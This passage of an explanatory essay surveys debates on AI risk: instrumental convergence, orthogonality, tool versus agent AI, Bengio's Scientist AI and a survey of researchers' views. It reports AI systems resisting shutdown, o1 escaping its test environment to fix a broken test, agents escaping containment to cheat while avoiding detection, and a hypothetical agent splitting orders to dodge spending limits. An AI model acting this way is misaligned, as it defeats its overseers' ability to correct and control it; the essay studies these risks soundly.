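The second row shows LeCun's safeguard and the third shows Zador's retaliation, and both work. In the last row the safeguard is still there, but the designers did not think of the door. Richard Mallah, another participant, similarly said that there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective. Russell proposed no longer giving machines fixed objectives. A machine uncertain about what people wanted would have a reason to leave alone anything whose value was unclear.

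### What the 2019 exchange settled

LeCun also cited a real case of people correcting a bad objective, Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop maximising clicks. Russell answered that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, because the company made the mistake and then corrected it, and the software had no means of preventing the correction.

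LeCun ended by suggesting they might agree that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed only about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that nobody could change.

If an agent has a reason to keep its present goals, which is Bostrom's second convergent aim, it also has a reason to resist the updates LeCun relies on. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, came close to saying this when he suggested that future systems might be able to foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that people could use equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. This only helps if those systems have good objectives themselves.

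Bengio, who acted as a mediator, thought the disagreement depended on whether people could handle imperfect objectives. He said it wasn't clear that they could, but it seemed reasonable to think they would be able to in future. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* warns that the exchange may confuse newcomers. Much of the confusion comes from the participants answering different questions. Russell proved what the best plan was in one model, while LeCun and Zador were discussing what engineers would probably build, so neither side's argument can settle the other's question.

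### Which premise each side rejects

The argument that Bostrom and Russell defend has roughly these steps:

1. Skill at finding means to ends does not determine an agent's final goals.
2. People will build highly capable systems that pursue goals in the world.
3. For most goals, it helps to stay in operation, gain resources and keep the goal unchanged.
4. The designers may fail to rule out harmful ways of doing these things.
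5. People may then be unable to stop or correct the system.
6. A highly capable system could therefore cause a catastrophe, even if nobody gave it a wish for power.

Pinker accepts premise 1. In a conversation with Russell (Future of Life Institute, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell*, 2020), he said they probably agreed that intelligence does not imply particular goals, "at least not by definition". LeCun and Zador assert the same premise in their article. So the charge of confusing intelligence with motivation does not apply to Bostrom or Russell, though it may apply to *The Terminator*.

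The critics mainly object to later premises. Pinker rejects premises 4 and 5, because engineers test their products and because a machine without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He also doubts premise 2. In 2018 he called artificial general intelligence barely coherent as a concept and said he knew of no project to build it, a remark that is harder to defend now.

LeCun also rejects premises 4 and 5. He accepts premise 3 in a weak form, arguing that instrumental aims influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. He again cited orangutans, which would presumably benefit from dominating others but mostly don't try. This may be true of animals, but in Russell's model the robot's reason to disable the person is exactly as strong as its reason to fetch the coffee. On premise 2, LeCun said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since developers trained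 systems in advance and the systems then carried out their task without regard to the objective. Companies now sell agents that choose their own steps, so that reply has become weaker. Zador mainly disputed premise 3, because he doubted that harming people would often be the most effective plan.

Pinker's case against premise 4 is harder to reconcile with his acceptance of premise 1. He considers an AI that floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam, and calls such scenarios self-refuting. He writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an add-on to intelligence; "it *is* intelligence". But the AI has conflicting goals only if keeping the residents alive is one of them. The AI might be intelligent enough to know that the residents don't want to drown, but on Pinker's own account, whether it gives weight to that fact depends on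 its motives. His argument has more force for a system that developers have successfully trained to do what people mean, but whether they will succeed is the question that premise 4 raises.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) does reject premise 1. It argues that the paperclip scenario assumes an unrealistic separation between intelligence and values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Pinker, LeCun and Zador start from the same evolutionary history but conclude that designers can separate intelligence from the values that evolved with it. We can't tell from that history alone which view is right about machines, because it only covers organisms. If machines did acquire values the way organisms do, that would not be very reassuring, since one of those values would be survival.

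### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have a subtler objection to the same premise. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
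3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could end the human species.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that each requires a different sense of "intelligence". Premise 1 uses the general sense, in which a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, while Premise 2 uses the means-ends sense. If the meaning shifts between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

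They try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If they use the general sense, premise 2 becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. A machine that exceeded people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

If "intelligence" is meant in the means-ends sense, premise 1 becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaZero play chess and Go far better than any human, yet they threaten nobody, because they cannot consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to step outside the game and think about its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames. They say a general keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war, whereas a foot soldier looks for ways to carry out an order.

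Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent Go program. Defenders of the risk argument expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They do not expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of the first kind of thought would not also have the second, and conclude that the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary".

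The mathematician Olle Häggström answered within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that means-ends intelligence is enough for both premises, since it is hard to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. Müller and Cannon's example of the general supports this reading. She gives up a battle to win the war, so she has a much wider view than the soldier, but she hasn't questioned whether to win the war.

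Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce. Preserving ecosystems would usually produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. Russell had also asked, in the conversation with Pinker, why an agent would begin a process that would leave it failing at its current objectives. He added that people do change their preferences as they grow up, and that nobody should ignore this.

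In exceptional cases, a machine can best serve its goal by changing it. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers it a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. Agreeing produces more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its own goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The cases refute the strong version, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They are compatible with the weak version, that for almost any such pair there is some environment in which the two can go together.

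Cannon invited criticism of the paper on the forum LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One commenter replied that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it, so a hypothetical AlphaGo+++ could know everything that people believe about promises and still care only about Go. Another observed that people have general intelligence but very different goals, which some keep for decades. The examples included Adolf Hitler and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Reflection therefore does not bring all people to the same goals.

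Häggström concedes that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. That assumption would fail if three contested claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Bostrom had allowed for something similar, arguing that an agent might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts.

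Even if all three claims were true, humanity might not be safe. If pleasure were objectively the only thing that matters, a superintelligence would have a moral reason to replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best ethical outcome, though they add that it might not involve harming anyone.

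Müller and Cannon are right that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts between the premises, but the argument can be repaired by using the word in both to mean skill at planning and acting across nearly all domains. Premise 1 would then be that people may build a machine with far more of this skill than they have, and may be unable to control it. Premise 2 would be that such a machine could have almost any final goal. This removes the equivocation, but it makes premise 2 a substantial claim about how a very broad planner would treat its own goals. Müller and Cannon usefully show that this claim needs a defence, but they don't show that it is false.

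This repair also weakened Premise 1, from "would not control" to "may be unable to control". In the LessWrong discussion, one of the two authors accepted that the stronger wording might not be necessary, and that without it the argument would be structured differently. At the end of their paper, they also allow that they could be wrong and that highly capable means-ends AI could do a lot of damage if people designed or used it badly.

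### Whether a machine can acquire new desires

Premise 2 of the longer argument, that people will build capable systems that pursue goals in the world, leaves open how such a system would come about. Some writers have suggested that a narrow program could become a general agent by itself as it improved. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) deny this in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*. They use the traditional philosophical model in which action requires both beliefs and desires. In that model, improving a system's beliefs doesn't give it desires.

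Their central idea is that desires differ in how "productive" they are, meaning how many kinds of situation they can guide behaviour in. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position is unproductive. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play.

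The argument is that an agent can learn new beliefs from the world, for example by looking out of the window to see whether it is raining, but can derive new desires only from desires it already has. The new desires are never more productive than the old. AlphaZero can come to want to move a pawn from d2 to d3 because it wants a winning position, but it can't come to want paperclips. A specialised agent therefore stays specialised, however intelligent it becomes.

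This would rule out only one route to dangerous AI. Jebari and Lundborg accept that the desire to maximise the number of paperclips is very productive, and that an agent with this desire might come to see humans as a threat. They think people are unlikely to build such an agent by mistake, but they do not defend that view in detail.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that their argument leads to a regress. If all desires come from earlier ones, the argument can't explain how a machine gets its first. Ngo says an agent can acquire a desire in two ways. It can work out that something would help with what it already wants, or something can modify it, as training does. A program that starts with random settings has no desires, but after enough training on the game StarCraft it behaves as though it wants to win. A sufficiently varied training environment might produce a general agent in the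 same way.

Ngo also disputed their use of "intelligence" to mean an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition concerns goals in general. Under the narrower definition, Ngo pointed out, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. Even so, Ngo agreed that researchers need to distinguish agency from intelligence.

Jebari and Lundborg could answer that training is an outside influence, since they allow that programmers or natural selection can give a machine new desires. That would save their conclusion but remove most of its practical value. Developers routinely train systems for new abilities without specifying everything the training will produce. A general agent could therefore emerge without anyone intending it, whether or not philosophers count training as part of the agent.

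### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Russell still thinks that developers need to change how they design AI. In a December 2025 interview, he warned of extinction-level risks within five to ten years unless they did so and governments regulated AI effectively, according to StationLM's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). Podcasts Distilled's summary of the same interview, also titled *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), lists among its topics the "gorilla problem", Russell's name for the position of a species that has to live alongside a more intelligent one. The gorilla problem is easier to remember than the coffee robot, but it's a worse argument against Pinker, because he can reply that the species that displaced the gorillas had evolved to compete, which isn't true of the coffee robot.

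LeCun has kept to his 2019 position. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reported that he doubted superintelligence was around the corner when he spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes what appears to be a statement by LeCun in favour of "objective-driven AI". Such systems could only fulfil the goals people gave them, within safety guardrails they could not break. These guardrails would turn the safeguard in the second row of the table into an absolute rule. An absolute rule would be better than a penalty because no amount of coffee could outweigh it, but the designers would still have to remember to include one for the door.

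Bengio has moved further from LeCun. At the same summit, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Bengio reported that AI systems in controlled experiments had tried to resist shutdown while pursuing objectives. He now argues that advanced AI should resemble a predictive model of the world more than an agent with goals. Daou's *Safety vs Innovation* (2026) presents the two men's disagreement as one about balancing safety with innovation, but they also disagree about engineering. LeCun would give the machine a goal and constrain how it pursues that goal, whereas Bengio would rather not give it one, because even a harmless goal can give it a reason to stay switched on.

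## Whether high capability can be had without agency

Holden Karnofsky proposed building highly capable machines without giving them goals before Bengio did. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, written in 2012, he complained that researchers were neglecting an obvious way to do it. Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

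### Karnofsky's tool AI

The institute hoped to give a superintelligent agent a goal that was safe for humanity. Karnofsky put the chance that this would end in disaster above 90%, even if a hundred experts had checked the goal. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

Karnofsky's alternative resembled Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to follow it or ask for another. Nothing in its design would lead it to trick anyone, since it has no overall quantity to maximise.

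Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both calculate, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, including the action's likely effects and alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers who can separate calculating from acting can therefore choose which kind to build. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its candidate answers with their scores.

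He had replies ready for three objections:

- A tool might need to act in order to gather data. Karnofsky answered that it could recommend gathering more and let people decide.
- A machine that improved itself might turn into an agent. He thought a tool could go through a set number of improvements and come out as a better tool.
- People might build agents anyway, to gain power over rivals. He accepted this, but thought it called for security measures, because anyone that reckless would ignore theories about safe goals too.

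Karnofsky's proposal depends on the claim that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. He was less sure of this claim and called it an intuition.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might be the best design, but he denied that it was simple. Google Maps searches a road network that somebody has already mapped. A machine that could plan a cure for cancer cannot check every possible action, so it has to generate candidates, perhaps by doing original research and writing its own programs. The tool would then contain much of what makes a powerful agent hard to understand.

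He also thought that "explain the calculation" hid a difficult problem. The full reason for one of Deep Blue's chess moves is a tree of billions of positions. A system that explains itself to a person has to leave nearly everything out, so it needs a standard for what to keep. If that standard is how well things turn out, the explanation becomes a way of influencing the reader. One commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine does nothing but print that the patient will certainly die of it soon. The patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

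This example is an objection to a tool that scores its reports by their effects. It wouldn't apply to Karnofsky's program, which scores only the actions it considers and then describes them. But somebody has to write the part that describes them, and Yudkowsky was right that nobody had specified it.

Another difficulty, raised in the short post *Tools want to become agents*, is that when a user asks an AI for the best plan the available resources allow, the AI is one of those resources. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI run things. The user can refuse, but only by knowingly choosing a worse plan.

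### Why agents may outcompete tools

It is harder to refuse to use AI agents when competitors use them. The writer Gwern's argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts from the time that human approval takes. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. In general, if the person's share of the time is *h*, the process can never become more than 1/*h* times faster.

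Suppose a bank's software takes ten minutes to propose a trade, and a trader takes ten minutes to check it. If engineers cut the software's time to one second, the trader causes almost all of the delay. The better the software gets, the more the bank gains by removing the trader.

The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By Gwern's account, the errors that decided games increasingly came from the humans from about 2007, and some were misclicks.

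Gwern's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent, because acting improves learning. A program can do better if it chooses which part of a picture to examine, how long to work on a hard question, which examples to study next or which experiment to run. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that the human games did not contain. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when action doesn't help need never do worse than a tool, because it can always restrict itself to answering questions.

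Much of the action Gwern describes takes place inside the computer. A program that chooses where to look in a photograph does not control anything outside itself. AlphaGo played its practice games on a simulated board, and the finished program could just display its recommended moves. Running experiments supports Gwern's argument better, because a system has to act on the world to do it. Language models fit the argument less well, since they acquired much of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text. So Gwern gives good reasons to expect agents to beat tools in many markets, but weaker reasons to think that a tool could not be extremely capable.

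The worry that a tool might develop dangerous plans internally seemed mostly theoretical to Gwern until he saw how well GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical research, rather than the single mind that people pictured. One service would be developing new services. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, without any one system having to be such an agent. Customers could still order agents for particular jobs, but agents would be one of many kinds of product.

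Translation is his clearest example. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. If developers optimised it for quality and low cost, they would remove any computation that didn't help with translating. A system can therefore have great knowledge and a very limited task.

Drexler applied the same reasoning to Good's intelligence explosion. He argued that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. Progress could then accelerate across a whole industry without any program rewriting itself.

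Drexler also responded to the problems Yudkowsky and Gwern raised. If developers reward an advisory system for results, it has an incentive to manipulate its clients into accepting its advice. Developers could instead reward it for how well the advice would work if the client followed it. The system in the patient's case would then get no credit for causing despair. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

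He separated tactical from strategic decisions when discussing human approval. Traders and soldiers have strong reasons to hand over decisions that depend on speed. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and people can assess the advice they get, so there is less pressure to hand them over. On this view, a bank would replace its traders but keep its board. The argument is plausible for a single large decision, such as whether to go to war, but less convincing when a strategy emerges from thousands of small decisions that nobody reviewed.

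Drexler's later essay *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". People call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia can remain an expert while being unable to learn anything new. In healthy people learning and doing go together, but AI developers can separate them by training a model, testing it, and then deploying copies that no longer learn. Millions of copies may run at once for different customers. On this account, AI is a resource like electricity, so it makes little sense to ask what "the AI" wants.

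But people can use a resource to run an agent, as Drexler acknowledges in a footnote to the essay. He grants that powerful agents are possible and will cause security problems, but says their value is "surprisingly small" because other arrangements can do as much. The companies now selling agents evidently see more value in them. In 2023, Drexler accepted that language models had made general agents easier to achieve than he had thought. His account describes capability well, but it holds up less well as a forecast of what people would do with it.

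### Scientist AI

Neither Karnofsky nor Drexler showed how to train a very capable system and be confident that it had no goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, and that systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

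Bengio's project accepts this criticism of current methods and changes the training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would take a question and a possible answer, and output the probability that the answer is correct. One part of the system, the world model, would generate theories that explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, would use those theories to answer questions. In symbols, the probability they want is:

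P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) P(Y | X, T)

- X is the question, Y is the possible answer and D is the data.
- T is a theory that might explain the data, and the sum covers all such theories.
- P(T | D) is the weight of the theory. It depends on how well the theory predicts the data and how short the theory is. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit of length halves the weight.
- P(Y | X, T) is the probability of the answer if the theory is true.

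Suppose someone proposes to deliver a vaccine in unrefrigerated vans, and two theories fit the records equally well. The shorter theory is that the vaccine tolerates heat, which gives a 1% chance of harm. The other is that heat ruins the vaccine, which gives a 40% chance. The second theory is one bit longer, so it gets half the weight of the first, and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The probability of harm is therefore (2/3 × 0.01) + (1/3 × 0.40), or about 14%, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory would report 1%.

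In practice there are too many theories to add up, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum. It could answer directly or by averaging over some of the theories, and the two answers should agree. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests ordinary language models for this kind of consistency and explains that without it, a system's answer depends on how the user breaks up the question.

#### Why it would have no goals

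Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. The researchers think that removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They try to remove goal-directedness and to reduce affordances to printing a probability.

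The Scientist AI proposal defines goal-directedness as an arbitrary preference for one outcome over another. A program that estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat or a dog has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers make cats count double. Training a Scientist AI would have a single best solution, the correct probability given the data, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for the effects it would have. More computing power should bring the system being trained closer to that solution, making it safer and more accurate.

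The training would also distinguish "somebody wrote that X" from "X is true". Authors lie, make mistakes and have aims of their own. A model that imitates them learns from all of this, but one that explains why they write what they do can represent it without copying it. To stop predictions from fulfilling themselves, users could ask what would happen if the system did not exist. An election forecast made on that assumption cannot be a means of influencing the vote.

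The weak point is the assumption that the system is "perfectly trained". Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network will only approximate the best solution. An error that happened to favour one outcome would be a small preference of the kind they want to exclude. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formalises their case and shows, among other results, that with enough computation the system's probabilities for observable statements converge on the correct ones. Experiments are needed to find out how close a system of practical size would get.

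#### What has happened since 2025

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the idea. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the intended system as "highly intelligent yet incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own".

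Most of what LawZero announced in the summer of 2026 was theory and preparation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presented the formal safety case on 2 July. On 27 July LawZero (2026) reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which would help it train and evaluate "core components" at scale. That wording suggests that the decisive tests had not yet been run.

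#### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even a perfect Scientist AI could become part of an agent. A user could ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, have a simple program carry out the answer, then feed in the result and ask again. In Karnofsky's terms, the user has replaced "explain the action" with "carry it out". The predictor would still have no goal, but the combined system would pursue the user's goal with the predictor's intelligence and whatever access the program had.

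Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their technical answer is a guardrail, a second Scientist AI that estimates the probability of harm from each question or answer and withholds the answer if the probability is too high. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail would block the unrefrigerated vans. But someone who stole the model could leave out the guardrail, and the researchers say security, laws and treaties are also needed. Their design is a promising response to unintended goals, but it offers much less protection against goals that people choose.

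### From intelligence to power

The person who builds that loop still has to connect it to something. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this step central in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have accumulated knowledge and technology. AI adds to that technology, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who also use AI.

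Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that however capable AI systems become, society should focus on keeping them from gaining power, through limited access, monitoring and human control. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

This is a strong reply to anyone who infers domination directly from intelligence, but it is less reassuring if institutions grant access freely. Bengio and colleagues observe that an internet connection, which may seem to allow only a narrow range of actions, lets hackers do great damage and now lets the head of an organisation do the whole job remotely.

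*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats capability as one of several factors in a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system, along with the system's autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, and the weakness of the safeguards. It then traces a possible path to disaster in which a hazardous process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and society cannot recover. Each stage needs its own evidence, and a brilliant result on a mathematics test is very little evidence about the later ones. The analysis is conceptual and gives no probability of extinction.

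They also describe paths that need little or no autonomy. People can do severe harm with a system that works exactly as intended, and institutions can hand over important decisions one after another until they can't realistically take them back.

Gwern's account of Google Maps shows on a small scale how a program can have influence just by giving answers. Google Maps changes traffic because thousands of drivers follow its directions, even though it doesn't control their cars or the traffic lights. When each driver takes the route that is quickest for them, everyone's trip can become slower, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

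### Planning a vaccine campaign

A hypothetical case shows how the risks differ. A health ministry has six weeks to vaccinate a region of a million people against measles, and it asks an AI system for a plan to deliver as many doses as possible.

When the system is used as a tool, it ranks several plans. The first would deliver 900,000 doses, nearly all of them in the cities, and the second would deliver 820,000 but reach the villages where the outbreak began. The officials realize they asked for the wrong thing and choose the second, which they can do only because the summary mentions the villages. By the fourth week they trust the system and approve its daily changes without reading them.

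Used as an agent, the same system can order supplies, book staff and send text messages to residents. When a refrigerated van breaks down at five in the morning, it sends another within minutes. With the tool, the doses would have spoiled before anyone reached the office. But the agent also starts on the city plan at once, because that plan delivers the most doses. It may discover that frightening messages raise attendance, or that splitting an order in two avoids a spending limit. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes recent incidents of such behaviour, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection.

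| Risk | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The stated goal leaves out the villages | Officials can correct it before anyone acts, if the summary mentions the villages | The city plan goes ahead until somebody notices |
| Officials stop checking | Grows as they come to trust the system | Grows too, and fewer steps wait for a check |
| A minister wants to favour loyal districts | Remains, though staff have to carry out the plan and may object | Remains, with fewer people in a position to object |
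| Frightening messages or split orders | Arises only if an official acts on the suggestion | Remains, unless limits on access or monitoring prevent it |
| A forecast of shortages starts a rush for doses | Remains if the ministry publishes the forecast | Remains if the agent warns residents |
| Doses spoil while a decision waits | Remains | Much smaller |

The ministry could also let the agent replace vans and fill gaps in the staff rota by itself, while sending any change to the plan, the budget or the messages through a guardrail and then to an official. The guardrail would stop the unrefrigerated vans, but it would block the city plan only if somebody had counted neglected villages as a harm.

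## What surveys of AI researchers show

In the vaccine case, the ministry could set up the same system as a tool or as an agent. Many AI researchers use the two words as predictions about what advanced AI will turn out to be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

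### The survey and the interviews behind it

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also approached about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study.

Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also said how soon they wanted people to build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage about AI, and rated the statements again.

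The statements came from interviews that the researcher Vael Gates conducted in early 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers and selected 92 of them at random from submissions to two major conferences. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety arguments from 42 of the transcripts, and turned the top nine into statements.

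Gates had also asked the researchers directly about self-preservation, using the example of an AI chief executive that leaves information out of a memo so that nobody will shut it down. Of the 91 researchers who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point, including 15 who also called it invalid. The other 36 only called it invalid. The most common objections were that designers wouldn't give a machine such an objective and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. LeCun had made much the same replies to Russell.

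Field's results before the reading were as follows. The last column shows what each statement is about.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | Timing |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | Moral status |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | Capability |
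| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | Agency and motivation |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | Risk |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | Control |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | Motivation |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | Priorities |
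| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | Priorities |

Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, so their averages come from very few people. All nine averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that seven safety researchers answered. The industry averages are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that fourteen people from industry answered.

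The professions were much less divided on the two statements about goals than on whether people can always turn AIs off and whether the risks are overstated. Safety researchers disagreed only mildly that future AIs would be tools, and they were only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives. Because the survey included so few safety researchers, this is only weak evidence that the professions disagree more about control than about whether machines will have goals.

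### What the clusters combine

Field found the clusters by checking which answers went together. People who expected AI to be a tool without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always switch AIs off. They knew less about AI safety and wanted AGI sooner. People who expected AI to have a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. They knew more of the safety terms and were more cautious about building AGI.

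Field calls these correlations strong, but included any of 0.25 or more. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The analysis grouped beliefs rather than people, so it doesn't show how many respondents held all the beliefs in either cluster.

Each cluster's name combines a claim about agency with a claim about control, but either claim can be true without the other. A stolen model that answers questions about making pathogens is a tool, but its developer can't switch it off. A chess engine pursues checkmate, yet any user can close the program. Someone could therefore expect AI to remain a tool and still fear a catastrophe, or expect it to become an agent without fearing one.

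Some of Field's respondents made such distinctions when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that language models have no motivations of their own. Another thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a serious danger in which AI is a tool.

The statement that self-preservation and control drives will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs has a similar problem. Bostrom's argument for machine self-preservation doesn't rely on any such drive, so someone who accepted his argument could reasonably disagree with the statement. Someone could also agree with it because of films like *The Terminator*, without knowing his argument. The 51% who agreed may therefore have had quite different reasons.

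### Whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Field bases this mainly on how well respondents knew terms such as "instrumental convergence".

The abstract gives 21% as the share of respondents who "had heard of" that term, but the share was at least 37%. Respondents chose from five options: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, and know it well. The 21% chose one of the last two. A table shows that 63% chose one of the first two, which leaves 16% who knew a little.

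Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its technical name. In the same survey, half the respondents expected AIs to have self-preservation drives, though far fewer knew the term for the argument that AIs would protect themselves. Many were also unfamiliar with a term from ordinary machine learning, as 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields.

Of the people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 20 people knew the term well, so 29% is six or seven people, and the gap could easily be due to chance. A larger gap appeared for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew that term agreed that people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

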